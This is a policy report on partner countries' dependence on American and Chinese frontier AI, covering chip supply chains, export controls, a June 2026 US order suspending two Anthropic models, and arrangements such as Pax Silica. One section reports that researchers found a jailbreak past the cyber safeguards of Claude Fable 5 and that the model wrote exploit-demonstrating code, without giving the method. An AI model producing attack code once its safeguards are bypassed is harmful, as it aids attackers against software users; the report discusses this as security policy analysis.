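# Access dependence and exit options in international frontier AI arrangements

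## What does it mean to depend on another country for frontier AI?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Firms in the United States and China train nearly all of them, and most other countries get theirs from American companies. A ministry in one of these countries usually uses such a model by sending text over the internet to a computer, where the model produces a reply. The ministry does not own the computer or have a copy of the model, and the company that runs the service is subject to American law.

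Access dependence means relying on a supply of AI models or computing power that another state can interrupt and that is costly to replace. A provider state has legal authority over the developer, the chips or the cloud service. A partner country obtains frontier AI through an arrangement with a provider state or its firms. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) similarly distinguish "producer states" (in practice the United States and China) from "dependent states" (all others, to varying degrees). They wrote after a US export-control directive in June 2026 led the developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for users everywhere.

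### The supply chain, layer by layer

The chain begins with the machines that make chips. The most advanced chips need lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists only one supplier of them, ASML in the Netherlands. The Dutch government can refuse exports, and the US government can refuse some, because its foreign direct product rules claim authority over some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, added to these rules and changed the controls on chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A ministry that uses AI would probably not notice an interruption at this layer for years, because chip factories would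 keep running the machines they have. Replacement is also slow, because new chip-making capacity takes years to build, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy.

The chips come mostly from one designer and one manufacturer. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models), and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Taiwan has authority over the factories, while the United States claims authority over the chips, even after a foreign company has built them into its own server. In November 2026 the Bureau used this power again. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced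 chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and the Commerce Secretary may designate more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Such a measure affects the buyer when its next order fails to arrive, perhaps weeks or months later.

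Data centres house the chips. The country where a data centre is located can close it or cut its power, and its operator can turn customers away. US law may also apply. Under the November rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs US authorisation before it uses the controlled chips to give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts that limit at the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a very small cluster by current standards.

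Many users rent computing time from a cloud company, and they can lose access faster than if they owned the machines. Early in November 2026, before the new rule took effect, the American firm Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to China's Tencent after US officials expressed concerns, according to ChinaTalk. Frontier developers often rent too. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI.

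A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private, while other developers, the leading ones of which are now Chinese, publish theirs. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall that copy, though the developer can decline to publish its next model. The November rule also removed a US export control on model weights, which the Bureau had earlier said it would not enforce. The removal offers partner countries little reassurance, because in June the Commerce Department acted through a directive to one company and needed no new general rule.

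API access comes at the end of the chain. The user reaches the model over the internet, while the weights stay with the developer. The developer can cut off access immediately, either by choice or because the provider state orders it to.

### What keeps working after a cut-off

How soon a cutoff hurts depends on whether the user relies on a stock or a flow. Installed chips and downloaded weights are stocks, which keep working when deliveries stop. API replies and rented computing time are flows that the user consumes as they arrive, so an interruption hurts immediately. New chips and new model versions are also flows, but they add to a stock, so losing them hurts gradually.

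How quickly a country without new chips falls behind depends on how fast the rest of the world adds computing power. Stanford HAI reports that global AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that pace held, a small country that could buy no more chips would have about 30% of its original share of world compute after one year and 9% after two. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a slower rate for new supply, with the computing power of chips sold each quarter growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the installed total grew at that rate, the country would still lose 60% of its remaining share each year. This hardly matters for an office that sorts the same forms every year, but it matters a good deal for a team defending a power grid against attackers who have newer models.

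Under the November rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can also need a fresh US authorisation if their use changes, and centres that were already selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Providers that fail to get one face restrictions on future exports, ChinaTalk reports. The provider state cannot easily stop a chip that is running abroad, but it can make future deliveries conditional on how the owner uses the chips it already has. The rule is aimed at Chinese customers, and this part of it does not cover a ministry using its own chips for its own work. The precedent is still relevant to anyone who assumes that the US cannot restrict the use of chips once they are installed abroad.

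### Three tests

Reliance on a foreign supplier is ordinary, and most of it is harmless. To count as access dependence it has to pass three tests:

- The supply is important, so that something of consequence stops or gets worse without it.
- Another state is able to interrupt it, whether or not that state currently wants to.
- Replacing it costs a lot in money, time or lost performance.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* sorts dependencies in a similar way, by exposure, importance and the levers available, and recommends restraint where exposure is high but strategic importance is low. The institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* goes further and argues that governments are wrong to treat reliance on partners as a threat in itself, since most of them cannot be fully self-sufficient and what they need is agency and choice. That seems right, but a country has little choice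 where a supply passes all three tests, so whether reliance is a threat still has to be judged for each use.

Importance is the hardest of the tests to judge at present. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, which would make it very important. They also concede that the danger lies mostly in the future, since most successful break-ins today still exploit ordinary security lapses.

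### How concentrated the supply is

How hard it is to replace a supplier country depends on how many alternatives exist, and there are few. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that reports Epoch's yearly figures second-hand, puts it at 60 to 63% of new compute for 2022 to 2024, about 72% for 2025 and 78% for the first half of 2026.

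That leaves roughly 18% for the rest of the world over the whole period, and this overstates what other governments control, because American cloud companies build data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent capacity in places such as Johor, Malaysia. Epoch AI, counting by owner instead of location, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90%. Epoch AI's May 2025 count of GPU clusters put the American share at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15%, with marginal shares for Germany, Japan and France.

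A simple count of models looks less lopsided. Epoch's list of notable models for 2025 includes 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, according to South Korean science ministry figures cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). But notable models are not necessarily frontier models, and Brookings does not rate the Korean ones as equal to the best American and Chinese systems. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's data to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute.

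China is the best available example of a country replacing a lost supply. When official Nvidia exports paused after US controls tightened, Huawei became the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Yet Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China also started with a large chip industry, which hardly any partner country has.

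### The tests on three cases

Suppose a ministry uses an American model by API to process benefit claims. Access to the model is important if the staff who once did the work by hand have left, and the United States can interrupt that access within a day. Switching to a rival American model may take only some rewriting and retesting, and would help if the supplier raised its prices or went bankrupt. But it would not help if an American order covered both firms, so a ministry that has prepared only for this switch still depends on the United States.

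Now suppose the same ministry runs an open-weight model on chips it has imported and installed. No foreign official can stop it from processing claims tomorrow by switching off a service. It still depends on other countries for new chips and new model weights, and the release of those weights may depend on decisions in China. This risk is gradual rather than sudden. The ministry may also be using a weaker model, and it has to employ people who can run it. If it rents the chips from an American cloud company instead of owning them, it loses most of the added protection. Japan's Noetra project shows the continued dependence on imported chips at a larger scale. Noetra is developing Japanese models for robotics and industry, and its planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, which Brookings describes as still exposed to US jurisdiction.

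Finally, a country may host a data centre that an American company owns and runs. The host could cut off the electricity as a last resort, but the operator decides who uses the chips, and the host's own ministries may still reach the models inside by API, as they would from abroad. Hosting changes the result of the tests only if the contract reserves capacity that the host could keep using during a dispute. If anything, the November rule favours this kind of presence over a locally owned one. In the five countries that National Law Review lists, the licence requirement does not apply to end users headquartered in the United States, provided the required monthly reports are filed. An American company can therefore bring chips to its own site in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor's supplier must apply for one. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge made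 a related complaint about Britain, arguing that its large infrastructure investments were leading to "managed dependence" rather than lasting sovereignty.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard source for the idea that trade gives one state power over another is the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, trace the academic study of geoeconomics, the use of trade and finance for political ends, to this book. Hirschman examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. He denied that trade must be politically harmless because both sides enter it freely and gain from it, a point that Conversable Economist's *Geoeconomics and Rethinking the Logic of Trade* (2026) quotes from Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's article.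 As Liu and Yang (2025) restate his argument in *International Power*, the power comes from the ability to interrupt trade or threaten to, which every sovereign state has because it controls its borders and its firms.

Hirschman called this the "influence effect". *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* describes it as a dominant state structuring its trade so that disruption hurts its partners. The asymmetry is what matters, and Hirschman revisited it critically decades later in *Beyond asymmetry*. If a foreign ministry loses access to a developer's AI, the developer loses one customer among many, while the ministry loses the tool it works with.

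In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman examined how people respond when a firm, organisation or state they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change things from inside, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes members put off leaving and try voice for longer. British debate about AI divides along roughly these lines. *Locked in*, from the London think tank IPPR, describes one camp that would accept dependence on the United States and negotiate the best terms it can get, and another that would spread Britain's reliance more widely and build technology that others depend on.

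Loyalty is hard to tell apart from a lack of alternatives. Brookings observes that middle powers such as Japan and South Korea still support frameworks convened in Washington despite growing suspicion of American reliability. Brookings says this is because they have not built a framework of their own, which would mean they stay because they lack an alternative.

"Exit" can also mean several things. One is changing supplier, a purchasing decision that a ministry can make without asking anyone abroad. This reduces access dependence only if the new supplier answers to a different state or cannot take back what it has supplied, as with downloaded weights.

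Leaving an intergovernmental arrangement is a diplomatic act that need not change what a country buys. Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI supply chains, had 24 signatories by September 2026. A member could leave and keep using American models if Washington allowed it, but it is unclear whether Washington would. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that described signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter, and Brookings notes that the draft never names China. On a broad reading of the draft, a country that joined a separate effort to build its own fallback would already be on its way out of Pax Silica.

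Withdrawing from a treaty is a legal act, subject to any notice period and continuing duties the treaty sets. It also releases the other side from its commitments to the withdrawing state. If a treaty contained an access guarantee, a commitment by the provider state to keep supplying models, a partner that withdrew would lose the guarantee while its ministries still relied on those models.

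## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

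### From a voluntary scheme to a ban

Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It created a voluntary framework for the government to evaluate frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points out that the order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. A foreign government that read it would have had little reason to expect a licence requirement that month.

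Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anyone who bypassed all of Fable's safeguards would therefore have something close to Mythos.

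Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way past some of those safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

The events of Friday 12 June are known partly from unnamed sources. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an official who said the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, mentioning a national security threat but giving no details. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also described the earlier request, saying that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that it refused.

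The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Commerce Department did not publish it, but Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's account. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a separate licence for any transfer of the models to any country or "foreign person" until further notice. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason. The restriction applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official separately confirmed that the department had issued the directive, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

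Anthropic disabled both models worldwide that evening, and customers had no warning. If the source's account of the 1 p.m. call is right, the shutdown came less than a working day after the first deadline.

The cutoff did less damage than its speed might suggest. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations are likely to have built much on it. Many customers could also switch back to Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed online only because Lutnick's letter did not name them. Lutnick could have written an order covering every Claude model just as quickly.

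Unlike in an ordinary export ban, American customers also lost access, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Their loss of access probably helped foreign users, since it gave American companies their own reasons to want the ban lifted. After the shutdown, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which users were foreign nationals and to be ready to block them. A developer that can do this could comply with a similar order without cutting off any Americans, so foreign users may not have the same help next time.

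### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and government agencies. All the approved organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5.

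Even the approved organisations had little assurance of keeping their access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which draws on a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

The department ended the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick confirmed this in a post on X and wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

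Mythos 5 took longer than Fable to reach foreign users. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of American organisations and was still discussing international partners with the government. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, began testing it in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Accounts differ on what access ENISA had before the ban. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June and that the EU lost it days later. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes talks that were still under way but also lists ENISA among the bodies cut off. The usual figure of 18 days applies to Fable, while at least one allied agency waited nearly three months for Mythos 5, the model that mattered most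 to cyber defenders.

When the controls ended, Anthropic also promised to give US officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear whether the government required these promises in exchange for lifting the controls, though Lutnick's second letter cited a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases. Anthropic made no comparable promise to foreign governments in the same announcement, although many of their agencies and companies had also lost access.

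### The legal basis

US export law covers physical goods and also "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. New controls usually apply to everyone and often follow public consultation. The Bureau can act more quickly by sending an "is-informed" letter, in which it confidentially notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement applies at once. The Bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

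The letter to Anthropic relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A section of the regulations, § 744.22(b), allows the Bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

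Both grounds fit the order awkwardly. The regulation applies to a short list of countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Germans. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The statute requires an interagency and public notice process before the department controls an emerging technology, and four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked who in the administration could restore access and what criteria they would use. Members of Congress still did not know the answers to these basic questions six days into the ban.

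A larger legal problem is whether API access is an export. When a user in Paris sends a question to Fable 5, only text crosses the border. The Bureau had long treated this kind of remote use as outside its authority. Mayer Brown cites three of the Bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using software through the cloud is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. The unenforced control on model weights from the Biden-era diffusion rule of 2025 did not cover use of a running model. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the Bureau authority over remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the Bureau already had that authority.

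Two main arguments support the department's position. One concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. If users can copy a model's abilities this way, then access gives away some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on this argument because the regulations already deal with a similar case. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the rules.

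Rozenshtein suggests the other argument, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information someone needs for a cyberattack tool. He calls the legal framework plausible on its face, but this theory supports controlling only dangerous answers. To justify a ban on every use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop dangerous answers. The blanket ban probably went further than the law allows, though the question is unsettled.

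On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington, DC, asking the judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export statute and that federal law protects "informational materials" from some controls. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the executive branch needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. According to Rasser, Legion told the court that losing Fable was eroding its viability as a business. Legion dropped the case after access returned, its law firm said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful, and the department can claim the same authority again.

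Contracts offered little protection either. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without any contractual remedy. Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), but it sued the government. A promise from Anthropic to keep supplying a customer would hardly have helped, because Anthropic faced criminal penalties for doing so. Anthropic publicly objected to the order but obeyed it the same evening, and a partner country should expect any American developer to do the same.

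### Was the security concern justified?

The government's case has come mostly from people outside the department that acted. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and described the result as a working cyber weapon. He said the administration turned to export controls reluctantly, after Anthropic chose to keep selling the model rather than make it safe.

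Anthropic gave a different account in its statement of 12 June. It said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to the statement, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to meet this standard, nobody could release a new frontier model.

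In its fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic named the models it had tested and said that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. It also disclosed that in one case Fable had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. This sounds more serious than fixing bugs, but Anthropic said that every model it tested could do it too, including its small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

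If these results are right, the ban denied foreigners very little that was dangerous, because a Chinese model offered the same capability. But the results come from Anthropic, which had a great deal to gain from them. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. A published statement from the center would be stronger evidence than Anthropic's account.

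The government has a better argument that does not depend on the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model, and that only safeguards separate Fable from it. Anthropic also concedes that someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. An official who learned that outsiders had bypassed part of the safeguards within days of launch could reasonably have worried about what they would find next. That worry would justify urgent testing, but it is harder to see why it would justify banning every foreign user and no Americans, as the letter did on its face.

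Anthropic eventually made a modest fix by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also stops more harmless coding requests. Rasser argues that a narrow jailbreak should lead to a patch and closer monitoring, with temporary restrictions reserved for worse cases. Users went 18 days without the model before they got the patch. The department saw that period as a success, and its spokesman Benno Kass pointed to how quickly it had resolved its concerns.

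Some reporting suggests that US officials were more worried about China than about the jailbreak. WIRED reported that officials were alarmed to learn that SK Telecom, a South Korean carrier with alleged links to China, could use Mythos through Project Glasswing. The White House told Anthropic to cut the company off, and Anthropic did so immediately, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. The journalist Luke James reports that SK Telecom denies any ties to China and told a Korean newspaper that the anonymous claims "lack verified facts". If WIRED's sources are right, one foreign company lost access because of a private instruction, before any legal order existed.

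Semafor's sources also said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. This is the weakest claim in the story. Fortune (2026) notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

The US government and Anthropic were also already in dispute. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but it does mean that a partner country could lose access because of a dispute it has no part in, however good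 an ally it has been.

### How allies responded

The order came three days before the G7 summit in Evian, France, as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that Washington should not discriminate against trusted partners and challenged reporters to find one more trusted than Europe, according to *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026). DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported that President Macron warned that France would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight, and that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access. *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, described the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

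Britain asked for an exemption. Several outlets reported that Washington told Britain there was "zero chance", but the phrase seems to come from one unnamed source in the Telegraph. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, which credits that source, said only that the White House was poised to refuse. It also reported that officials expected to relax the rules for the whole world rather than for one ally. Britain received no public exemption, and its users regained access to Fable on the same day as everyone else.

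Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron used the summit to explore a scheme in which "trusted partners" would keep access to the most advanced models. Meanwhile, Brussels held talks with the White House. The Next Web observes that the EU had to negotiate with the government that could switch the models off rather than the company that made them.

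There is little sign that this lobbying changed the outcome. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited progress with Anthropic, and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos were American. Trump did soften towards Anthropic after meeting its American chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the summit, and the press credited that meeting for the change. Allied leaders may have influenced him there in private.

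The United States did not openly use the order to coerce allies. The stated concern was security, and in his letters Lutnick set conditions for a company and asked nothing of foreign governments. In Hirschman's terms, the United States showed that it had the power to interrupt a supply but made no evident attempt to exploit that power. This is little comfort to allies, who now know how quickly a president who did want something from them could act. Two days after the controls ended, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still keeping allies away from the most powerful models and increasingly judging partners by how they could help the United States win the AI race.

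### GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5.1

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the Mythos ban, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In a passage that Mayer Brown quotes, OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request and called the limit a short-term step toward wider release. The result for foreign customers was much the same as under the Mythos exemption, since American officials had a say in who could use the models first. But this time the Commerce Department didn't need to send a letter, there was no order to challenge in court, and customers lost no existing access. Such delays are easy to overlook, and they could become routine if the government turns them into the "repeatable process" that OpenAI said it was helping to develop.

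In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given its next model, Mythos 5.1, to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. The institute, a government body that examines frontier models for dangerous abilities, had worked with Anthropic on Fable's safeguards before the June launch. The Cabinet Office did not criticise Anthropic and said the institute continued to work closely with the company. According to The Next Web, it also pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Bloomberg reported that ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1 either, though it had finally begun testing the previous version.

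The British case is based on one newspaper's report, and Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment from the trade publication ITPro. The lack of early access is less dramatic than a worldwide shutdown, but it may matter more to Britain. A government that cannot examine a model before release must rely on the developer or Washington to tell it what the model can do, and it has less time to prepare its own defences. Whatever Anthropic's reason was, Britain had early access to another company's model that month but not to Anthropic's.

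## What do the present arrangements promise partner countries?

A government that relies on an existing arrangement needs to know what it will receive, what it gives in return, who can suspend the supply, what say it has in that decision, and what it would keep if it left. The table shows this for the main American arrangements and what China offers.

| Arrangement | Supply | Partner's side | Who can suspend | Partner's say | Kept on leaving |
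|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion rule (January 2025, never enforced) | Chips, with a cap for most countries | Security conditions; an agreement with Washington could double the cap | US Commerce Department | None over the rule itself | Chips already delivered |
| US–UAE partnership (May 2025) | Chips and a large data-centre campus | Investment in US data centres; tighter security rules | Commerce, through export licences | Private talks; full terms apparently unpublished | Buildings, power supply, any chips that Emirati firms own |
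| Pax Silica (December 2025, non-binding) | An intention to give "trusted partners" access | Cooperation on supply chains and on protecting technology | Each government, for its own exports | Working groups, but no votes | Whatever it has bought; the text has no withdrawal terms |
| American AI Exports Program (2026) | Packages of mostly American hardware, models and services | Payment; other terms are in private contracts | Commerce, and the seller if the contract allows | Choice of package | Depends on the contract |
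| Project Glasswing (April 2026) | Use of Mythos by selected organisations | Participants share what they learn | Anthropic and the US government | None beyond asking | Repairs already made to its software |
| OpenAI for Countries (May 2025) | Local data centres and versions of ChatGPT | Money for local and American sites | OpenAI and the US government | Whatever it negotiates | Any site it owns, but not the model |
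| Chinese open-weight models | Weights to download | Compliance with the licence | Nobody, for weights already downloaded | None over future releases | The weights |
| Chinese infrastructure exports | Cloud services and data-centre equipment | Payment; contracts are mostly private | The supplier and Beijing | Whatever the contract gives | Installed equipment |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | A forum; no known promise of models or chips | Membership, which may annoy Washington | No known supply to suspend | A member's seat | No known supply to keep |

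Chatham House advises that countries aligning with a superpower should put the terms in writing where they can, including access guarantees and the conditions for suspension. None of the American texts discussed below sets out such terms.

### Chip quotas that never took effect

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule in its last week in office, sorting countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. About two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. The middle group contained all other countries, including India, Israel, Singapore, the UAE and several EU members such as Poland.

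A country in the middle group could import roughly 50,000 chips of the Nvidia H100 class through 2027. It could double that cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Small orders did not count towards the cap. Large American cloud companies could get approval to exceed the cap when building data centres, as long as they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

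Partners objected to the idea that the United States had to keep them at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. But a government could at least look up how many chips it could expect and what it would have to do to get more. None of the later arrangements publicly offers that.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply. A&O Shearman explains that the Commerce Department announced the rescission that month but formalised it only in November 2026, in the rule on remote access to chips. The department wrote then that the old rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For 18 months, the caps stayed in the regulations while foreign buyers relied on an announcement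 that officials would not enforce them.

Partners also lost a benefit through the rescission. According to Holland & Knight, it ended a scheme for approving data centres in advance, under which an approved operator did not need a separate licence for each shipment. Partner governments had no vote when the United States adopted or dropped these terms.

### The UAE's campus

Trump announced the AI partnership with the UAE on a visit to Abu Dhabi, two days after his administration dropped the Diffusion rule. Its centrepiece is a campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and American companies are supposed to operate the data centres. The first big project on the site is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI.

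According to the Commerce Department's summary at the time, the UAE agreed to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it gets at home. It also agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, including protections against chips being diverted. No full text of the agreement seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the UAE has any right to be notified or consulted before the US government stops a shipment.

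Chatham House calls the UAE a valued partner, not a vassal, and treats the deal as a good example of alignment from a position of strength, because the UAE used its energy and capital to win concessions. That may fairly describe what the UAE got, but its legal position is weaker than this suggests. The announcement did not itself authorise exports, and G42 had to wait until November 2025 for approval to import the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

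In July 2026, Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process for controlling AI, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The terms changed again that November, when a new rule required a licence for chips going to the UAE. Companies that Washington has preapproved may notice little difference, but American officials decide which companies to preapprove.

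If the partnership collapsed, the UAE would still have the buildings and the electricity, but the only chips it could count on would be those that an Emirati company both owns and runs. Even for these chips, the conditions can change after delivery. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as an apparent expansion of the Bureau's authority, because it puts duties on foreign data-centre operators that already have the chips.

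### What Pax Silica's members have signed

Pax Silica has many more members and a much vaguer text. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), though Brookings counted 24 in September. The EU joined in late June, after initial opposition from France.

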